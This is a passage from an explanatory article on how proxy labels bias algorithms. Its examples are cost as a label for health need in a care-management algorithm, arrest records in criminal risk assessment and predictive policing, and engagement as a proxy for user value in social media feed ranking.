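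The comparison reflects more than doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Still, it gives little support to the idea that human review will make up for a bad label, at least when reviewers see patients only after the algorithm has ranked them.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result, so the finding was not limited to one hospital. By one measure, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

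The researchers and the company tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers judged the result by a measure of health. But the experiment shows that the company could remove most of the measured disparity without using race as an input or inventing a new training method.

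### Savings, need and benefit

Cost was a reasonable choice because the program was partly meant to save money, and the patients who will cost the most may offer the largest savings. The rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. For an insurer that only wants to forecast next year's bills, cost is the target itself rather than a proxy.

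The objection to the label therefore depends on what the hospital wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and by that standard the label was biased. Total cost is also a questionable label for saving money. They cite evidence that care management programs do not reduce overall spending. The programs mainly prevent sudden declines in health that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. A hospital that wanted savings would have done better to predict avoidable cost. In the experiment, that label captured 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for total cost, and it also raised the Black share of the highest-risk group to 21.0%.

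Medical need has a weakness of its own as a target. The program exists to help people, and the sickest patients are not necessarily those it can help most. Imagine a man with six chronic conditions who already sees specialists every week, and a woman with two who has stopped taking her insulin because she cannot get to a pharmacy. A nurse who arranges deliveries might keep her out of hospital but do little for him. For a patient with features $x$, the benefit of the program is

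$$\tau(x) = E[H_0 - H_1 \mid X = x],$$

where $H_0$ is how ill the patient would be next year without the program and $H_1$ is how ill the patient would be with it. The records show only one of these for each patient. A hospital could estimate the average difference by assigning some places at random, but health systems usually assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

Obermeyer and colleagues openly assume that sicker patients benefit more from the program, and their case for a new label depends on this. If the assumption holds, ranking by cost gave places to White patients who would have gained less than the Black patients it passed over. If benefit has little to do with illness, ranking by chronic conditions may be no better than ranking by cost at finding the patients the program would help. The experiments measured who would get a place under each label but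 not whether anyone's health improved, so they cannot test the assumption.

*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) accepts that the new label estimates each person's need more accurately, but notes that it does not correct the unequal spending that distorted the old one. For example, a hospital could select patients fairly for its program and still provide unequal care to patients outside it.

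### A better label for knee pain

In the care program, the label carried an existing inequality into the model's predictions, but a study of knee pain shows that choosing a different label can expose an inequality that the usual measure has hidden. Black and low-income patients with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to doctors. Some doctors and researchers therefore suspected that the extra pain had a cause outside the knee, such as stress.

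Doctors grade the damage on a scale called the Kellgren and Lawrence Grade. Researchers developed it in the 1950s with a group of patients who were not very diverse, according to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021). A model trained on doctors' grades would miss whatever the grades miss, even if it copied them perfectly. The Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec and his colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer, instead trained a model to predict how much pain patients reported. They trained it on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

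To measure the racial gap, the researchers compared the average pain of Black patients and other patients whose knees were equally damaged. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{pain} = a + b \times \text{severity} + c \times G,$$

where $c$ is the gap that remains after taking severity into account. If a severity score captures the damage that causes the extra pain, $c$ will shrink. With doctors' grades as the measure of severity, it shrank by 9%. With the model's predictions, it shrank by 43%. The model saw only the X-rays, so the researchers concluded that much of the unexplained pain came from damage in the knee that the standard grades do not record. Models trained on a diverse group of patients did better than models trained on equally large datasets without minority patients.

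Leskovec's summary, "The pain is in the knee", overstates the result, because more than half of the racial gap was still unexplained. The unexplained part could come from damage that X-rays do not show or from causes outside the knee. The result could still matter for treatment, because doctors use severity to decide who should have a knee replacement. Patients with low severity grades are less likely to qualify and more likely to get opioid painkillers. The study did not test whether using the new scores would improve doctors' decisions.

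In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides about the two studies, Mullainathan concludes that "Choice of label dictates outcome". The knee study also shows that the more official measure is not always the better label. Doctors' grades look more objective than patients' reports of their own pain, but they left out information that the reports helped to recover.

### Changes since 2019

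On October 25, 2019, the day *Science* published the care program study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not anyone had intended them.

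Obermeyer and colleagues were by then working with the manufacturer, without pay, on a better measure of health for a future version of the algorithm. The NIHCM Foundation, which funded the study, says in its summary, *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, that the researchers also offered free help to others who wanted to remove bias from health algorithms. Neither the paper nor the summary reports that hospitals received a version with the new label. The 84% reduction is therefore an experimental result and does not show that patients' care changed.

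In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule requires the organizations it covers to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other decision tools in patient care (Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*). A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

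Another set of rules applies to companies that sell electronic health record software. From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it offered, such as a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These included the tool's intended use, known limits, training data and performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to a nutrition label.

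The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, finalized its decision to drop the model cards in October 2026. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the change as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on developers and healthcare providers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the rule eliminates the cards. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, and a few amendments follow on January 1, 2027.

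Model cards might not have exposed the problem with the cost label, because a card that reported how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would have shown good results for both Black and White patients. But a careful reader could have asked why the developer tested predictions of cost when the algorithm was intended to find patients with complex needs. Once the new rule takes effect, hospitals will still have a legal duty to look for discrimination in the tools they use, but the certification rules will no longer require software developers to provide the information that would help hospitals find it.

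## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Imagine two districts in which one resident in ten commits an offense each year. Police record 20% of the offenders in the first district and 40% in the second, where they patrol more often. The records therefore show offending rates of 2% and 4%. A model that learns from these records will rate residents of the second district as twice as risky, even though both groups are equally likely to offend.

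The hospital in the previous section could check its patients' costs against their laboratory results. Police seldom have anything comparable, because nobody keeps a full list of the crimes they missed. Police also create the label themselves, by choosing where to patrol and whom to arrest. Courts and prisons use risk assessment tools that predict whether police will arrest a person again, and predictive policing systems use past crime records to forecast where officers should go. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) counts predictive policing as a form of misalignment when the arrest data are biased.

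### Unequal recording

Let $Y^*$ be 1 if a person commits an offense and $Y$ be 1 if police record one. If police never record an offense that did not happen, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid G=g) = q_g \, P(Y^*=1 \mid G=g),$$

where $q_g$ is the share of offenders whom police record in district $g$. The records reveal only the product on the right. Rates of 2% and 4% would look exactly the same if police recorded 20% of offenders everywhere and the second district really had twice as many.

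Researchers need data other than arrest records to tell these possibilities apart. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did, because police concentrated on certain areas. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that some neighborhoods got more tickets than others for the same amount of speeding.

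The best-known dispute about risk assessment largely ignored the difference between rearrest and reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool used in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk. Critics of the investigation replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers then proved that a tool cannot generally meet both standards when the groups' rearrest rates differ. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of this work treated rearrest as equivalent to reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is an unbiased measure of rearrest but a biased measure of reoffending.

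Arrests are usually a feature as well as a label, since most tools count a person's past arrests. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), people often call a tool objective because it gives the same score to any two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record. In the opening example, however, two people with the same record may have committed very different numbers of offenses.

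### Selective labels

Before a trial, a judge may want to know whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Court records can answer this only for the defendants whom judges did release. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the recorded outcome as

$$Y = D \times Y^*,$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the defendant would cause trouble on release and $D$ is 1 if the judge allows it. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that the defendant went home and behaved well, or that the defendant was in jail and had no opportunity to do otherwise.

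Leaving jailed defendants out of the training data does not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on released defendants learns how people behave once a judge has decided they are safe enough to release. Missing data also affects tests of fairness. Coston and colleagues describe an analysis of New York's stop-and-frisk records in which a model's error rates could be equal across groups among the people police had stopped, but differ significantly between those groups when measured over all the city's residents.

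Researchers can get around this because some judges are more lenient than others and courts often assign cases more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) credits the approach to two studies of bail, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. To test a model, researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and hypothetically jail the 100 whom the model rates as riskiest. If 50 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include 130 who did, 20 fewer than among the strict judge's 800.

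This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because it includes only defendants the lenient judge released. It therefore cannot show whether the model would be right to release any of the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge kept in jail. Some methods supply the missing labels by assuming that judges are right when they consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant. If the judges share a prejudice, those labels will reflect it.

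Selective labels remain an active research problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues have applied to criminal justice decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines cases where the judge knows something missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing. In such cases, the records can give only a range for a model's performance, and only for certain error measures. An exact figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, whether the outcome was observed is unrelated to what it would have been.

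### Feedback between predictions and patrols

Predictions can also change the records that the next model learns from. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matched the city's demographics. The estimated users were spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the areas outside them.

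Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from the company PredPol on the police records. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Every day, the algorithm recommended extra patrols in the areas with the highest predicted rates. Those patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

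That result comes from unequal recording alone. To add feedback, the researchers increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and used the new records for the next day's predictions. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted areas and elsewhere kept growing. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows the effect of feedback if patrols find extra crime, but not how much they find in practice.

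PredPol told the news site Mic that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). This limits what the Oakland result shows about the company's product, but in giving this reason PredPol also concedes that some police records are poor labels. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drug crime because there was a survey to compare the police records with. She answers the objection that people don't always use drugs at home by saying that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession.

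Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the effect mathematically with an urn of colored balls. A city has one officer and two neighborhoods, A and B. Each morning someone draws a ball from the urn and puts it back, and its color decides where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that color. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is then

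$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

Suppose the crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are 10% and 11%. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, B would get 52.4% of them. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gains 54.8% of the new ones, because the officer visits B more often and finds slightly more crime on each visit. B's share keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol. If the two crime rates are equal, the split of patrols converges to a value that depends on the initial balls and on chance. Starting from one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely.

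Their correction discards records from a neighborhood in proportion to how often police go there. If officers make 90% of their visits to A, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If $p$ is A's share of visits, the chance of adding a ball is $p(1-p)\lambda_A$ for A and $p(1-p)\lambda_B$ for B. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for both, so the ratio of the two chances equals the true ratio of crime rates.

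Ensign and colleagues tested this on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, using the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn model moved toward sending it 100%, while the corrected one settled close to 56.7%. PredPol's predictions swung widely from one simulated year to another without the correction, and varied around 56.7% with it.

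Residents' reports of crime do not depend on where officers are, so including them weakens the feedback loop. If reports count as much as officers' own discoveries, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. But this result and the correction assume that reports and discoveries follow the true crime rate. If residents of A report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer than residents of B do, the system will still send A too few patrols.

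Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, the simpler practice of sending officers wherever recorded crime has clustered. They used Baltimore crime records to simulate 300 days under eight sets of conditions. On average, PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight, and in six it had the smallest racial gap in patrols relative to crime. But PredPol's patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight, while this happened in six under one version of hot spots policing and in three under another. PredPol's patrols shifted toward white neighborhoods in most of the simulations that used records of all crimes, but toward Black neighborhoods when the simulations used only aggravated assaults.

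The Baltimore study therefore weakens two common assumptions, that feedback is unique to predictive software and that Black neighborhoods are always the ones affected. It provides little evidence about unequal recording, because it treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened and uses the same reporting rate for every neighborhood. Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomized trial in Los Angeles, which found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine how patrols would change after long use. Comparing the algorithm with analysts also cannot rule out a bias that both share, and Lum and Isaac note that analysts have often worked from the same records.

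### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A developer might try to correct for uneven policing by giving a risk assessment model each person's neighborhood. This can backfire, as the theorem applied to hospital bills in the previous section shows. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share of them, and is probably less likely to offend again. But any new offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model given the neighborhood will raise that person's predicted risk, which is correct for predicting arrests but not offending.

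Under the theorem's sign condition, the developer should leave out a feature $Z$ whose correlations with the label and the target $Y^*$ have opposite signs among people with the same other features $X$. To see why, let $f$ be the average label among people with the same $X$, which is the best prediction without $Z$, and let $d$ be the adjustment that the model makes after learning $Z$. Among people with the same $X$, these adjustments average zero. The change in the mean squared error, measured against the target, is therefore

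$$E[(f+d-Y^*)^2] - E[(f-Y^*)^2] = E[d^2] - 2\,E[\operatorname{Cov}(d, Y^* \mid X)].$$

The term $E[d^2]$ is never negative, so adding $Z$ reduces the error only if the adjustments covary with the target strongly enough to outweigh it. When the prediction is linear in $Z$, each adjustment is a multiple of the difference between a person's $Z$ and the average among similar people, and the multiplier has the same sign as the correlation between $Z$ and the label. If the correlation between $Z$ and the target has the opposite sign, the covariance is negative and both terms increase the error.

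Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which neighborhood has no effect on behavior. Among people with equal past arrests, the covariance between heavy policing and future offending is $-\alpha\gamma\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the effect of neighborhood on arrests, $\gamma$ is the effect of behavior on arrests, and $\delta$ measures how much behavior persists over time. If each is 0.4, the covariance with future offending is −0.06, while the covariance with future arrests is 0.31. If arrests differed from offending only by random noise unrelated to the features, rather than by systematic error, extra information would never make the best available predictions worse.

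The researchers also used records of 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. A larger model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions. The smaller model ranked people by their risk of reoffending more accurately when the researchers assumed that people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and with the same record. The larger model was more accurate when they assumed that such people offended considerably more. Because the offenses were simulated, the experiment cannot establish which model the county should use. It does show that the choice depends on this difference in offending, which the county's records do not contain.

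### How well arrests measure different crimes

Many researchers accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of drug crime but defend arrests for violence as a measure of violent crime. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent crime, and the racial makeup of the people they arrest roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in national surveys. Earlier studies also found that police were less likely to arrest Black violent offenders than white ones, which is the opposite of what critics of arrest data might expect.

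Fogliato and colleagues tested this defense on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
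| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each place, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A risk assessment tool trained on both places would tend to underestimate the risk from people who resemble Memphis offenders, because fewer of their assaults lead to an arrest. It would also underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest.

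Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers could not tell from their data which matters more. They also tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race by controlling for other facts about each crime, but the direction of the effect depended on which crimes they examined. The 16 states may not represent the country, and some police forces may not report incidents that end without an arrest.

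In these figures, arrest is a better measure of murder than of robbery or rape. The direction of the bias also varies. Oakland's drug records overstated crime in non-white areas, whereas arrests for assault and robbery understate offending by Black people relative to white people. A correction that assumed arrests always overstate offending by Black people could therefore make predictions of violence worse.

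### Victim reports, convictions and missed court dates

Developers could reduce the influence of patrols on the label by training models on crimes that victims report, since these can be recorded without an officer nearby. But victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to US police in 2019, and reporting varies by place. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who used survey data on how often residents of each district suffered crimes and reported them. Two different models trained on the reported crimes predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less, regardless of the true crime rate.

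Courts examine the evidence before convicting, which should remove some wrongful arrests. But convictions also miss offenses that never led to an arrest, so a model trained on them inherits most of the gaps in the arrest data and adds any bias in the courts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, expresses more confidence in outcomes that depend less on police resources, such as failing to appear in court. Failure to appear is a direct label when a judge wants to know whether a defendant will return for trial, but it is a poor substitute for the risk of violence. Courts also observe it only for defendants they release.

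Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimate how much offending is missing from arrest records, so that developers can calculate the resulting bias in a risk assessment tool. Such work is still unusual. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) found that most research on racial bias in these tools effectively treats arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

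### Current use

Courts and prisons still commonly use predictions of rearrest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* names two British tools, OGRS and OASys, and says that many other countries have similar ones, though it is less clear how much police use them. According to the paper, the best model predicts rearrest over one or two years with just under 70% accuracy. That is modest for a common event, because if police rearrested 60% of a group, predicting rearrest for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

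In the United States, more than 60% of people live in places that use risk assessment tools before trial, according to a 2019 figure in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. New Jersey adopted such a tool statewide in 2017, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial has since fallen by 67%. According to the paper, the effect of risk assessment tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. In California, voters rejected a similar plan after advocacy groups objected to inaccuracy and bias in the predictions.

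## Engagement as a measure of what users value

Social media platforms record nearly everything their users do there, including which posts they open, how long they spend on them, what they share and whom they argue with. They do not record whether users were glad to have seen the posts, so they rank posts mainly by engagement, as a proxy for each post's value to the person who sees it.

### How ranking works

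A platform first gathers candidates, which include recent posts from accounts the user follows and often posts from other accounts too. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They included retweeting a post (passing it on to one's own followers), replying to it, watching a video in it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Finally, a formula combines the predictions into one score,

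$$s = \sum_k w_k p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform gives it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.

The platform can express its beliefs about value only through the weights it gives to predicted reactions. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted favorite, or like. The table applies weights of 27 for replies and 1 for likes to two invented posts and ignores all other reactions.

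| Post | Chance of a favorite | Chance of a reply | Score | User's own rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor's guide to fixing a leaking tap | 20% | 1% | 0.47 | 8 |
| A politician's insult aimed at the user's party | 4% | 5% | 1.39 | 3 |

The insult ranks first, although the user would rate it much lower. This can happen even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, because one angry reply counts as much as 27 favorites.

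With a reply weight below 4, the guide would rank first. But the lower weight would also reduce the score of a friend's request for advice before a job interview, which the user would be sorry to miss. That request might have the same two probabilities as the insult, and the formula cannot distinguish them because it counts replies regardless of why people write them.

### Inconsistent preferences

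Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result revealed preferences. Ranking by engagement applies the same idea to posts. The inference fails if people choose things they don't want. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) points out that a person may click on an item just to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

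*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of temptation in which each user has two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one deliberate. A user can keep scrolling on impulse after the point where they would have stopped on deliberation. The paper cites a study of online DVD rentals, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, which describes the same conflict in people who order films they think they ought to see and then keep putting off watching them.

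An invented case with round numbers shows how this misleads a platform. A woman opens a video app to see one video, which is worth 10 units to her. Each later video is worth 1, and each video takes up time that she could have used for something worth 2. After every video, she goes on to the next on impulse with probability $p$, so she watches $n = 1/(1-p)$ videos on average. Her net benefit from opening the app is

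$$10 + (n-1) - 2n = 9 - n.$$

If $p$ is 0.5, she watches two videos and gains 7. If the platform finds videos that raise $p$ to 0.9, she watches ten and loses 1. She would then be better off without the app, and if she realizes this, she will delete it. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that their model can produce both long sessions that users get little out of and engagement that climbs steadily until people abruptly quit.

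Even a platform that wanted to make this woman happy would make the same mistake if it had only her viewing time to go by. More viewing is not always bad, however. If the later videos became worth 3 units each instead of 1, every extra one would leave her better off. The platform would see longer sessions in both cases and could not tell from their length which had happened.

### What platforms changed

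Engineers noticed early that clicks were a poor label, because systems that ranked by expected clicks rewarded attention-grabbing headlines with little behind them. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies responded. Yahoo and Facebook began to use dwell time, the time a person stays on a page before coming back, and Facebook compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Later, Facebook and the news app Flipboard paid people to label examples of clickbait and trained models to recognize it. These models worked better than the hand-made measures.

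In 2012, YouTube began to favor videos that kept people watching over videos that attracted views. Watch time was harder to increase with a misleading thumbnail, but it did not separate absorbed viewers from those who regretted the time they spent. YouTube therefore also asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. In a 2021 blog post, its vice president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, explained that the company counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since most viewers never fill in a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. These predicted ratings are still a proxy for what viewers value, though a much closer one than views.

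In 2018 Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and his co-authors call an explicit proxy for well-being. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a significant comment 30. A comment earned the same points whether it came from a friend responding to a wedding photograph or a furious stranger. According to the Washington Post, company data scientists found in 2019 that posts with angry emoji reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of that emoji to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

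Each change fixed a problem that staff had already noticed. Stray and his co-authors criticize this approach as reactive and warn that a fix can introduce a problem that is harder to measure. For example, moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. By 2021, Facebook had published no evidence on whether its 2018 change improved users' well-being.

### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

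Outside researchers cannot usually see a platform's own tests, but they can ask users about the posts in their feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone and its effect on them, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

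The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

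The algorithm also favored tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24), and readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading its selection (−0.17). But they liked the selection as a whole very slightly more than the chronological one. They were dissatisfied only with its political tweets, which they valued less than those in the chronological selection. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, but readers reported more of every emotion, including both happiness and anger.

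A separate audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets. A comparison with a chronological feed can't show by itself that the algorithm works against users, because they might prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow. The survey answers make that explanation hard to defend for political tweets.

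Epstein and colleagues used a different standard of what is good for users, namely the users' own basic values. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American users of X which values, such as tradition or caring for others, mattered most to them, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They scored how closely each person's ranking of values matched the ranking in the posts, from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts that people followed matched moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm amplified among those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

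The same participants' behavior may explain this. The posts they favorited or reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to did not (the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of their reactions, but X weights replies heavily, so someone who replies to a post to object to it may get more posts to object to. Epstein and colleagues present this loop as a hypothesis. Their data on individual behavior contain just 961 reactions by 149 people, and nobody changed the weights to test the effect.

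### Experiments that change the feed

An audit can show that one list contains angrier posts than another. Researchers have to change what people see to learn whether the difference matters to those people over weeks or months.

The largest early experiments on social media feeds found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. In studies with Meta around the 2020 US election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less content from sources that shared their politics. The changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed reduced the time they spent on the platforms.

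*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without X's help, which was possible because X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. For about seven weeks in 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch affected life satisfaction or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one.

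The difference between the two groups may explain Meta's null results. Nearly everyone in those studies had used an algorithmic feed for years, so turning it off could not show what effect turning it on had originally had. However, neither turning the feed on nor turning it off had a detectable effect on life satisfaction or polarization. This is evidence against the stronger claims about engagement ranking, at least for effects that appear within seven weeks.

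Other experiments kept an algorithmic feed but changed what it favored. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 users of X in the summer of 2024, and the results appeared in *Science* the following year. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan hostility, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer polarizing posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed while people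 used the feed, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey afterward.

This experiment tests how hostile posts affect readers, and is weaker evidence that ranking by engagement puts those posts in their feeds. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking polarizing posts lower had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, so the platform might have lost little by showing fewer of them.

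*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. It covered 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election, and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two reordered posts to favor qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a fourth replaced them with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets with a range of political views.

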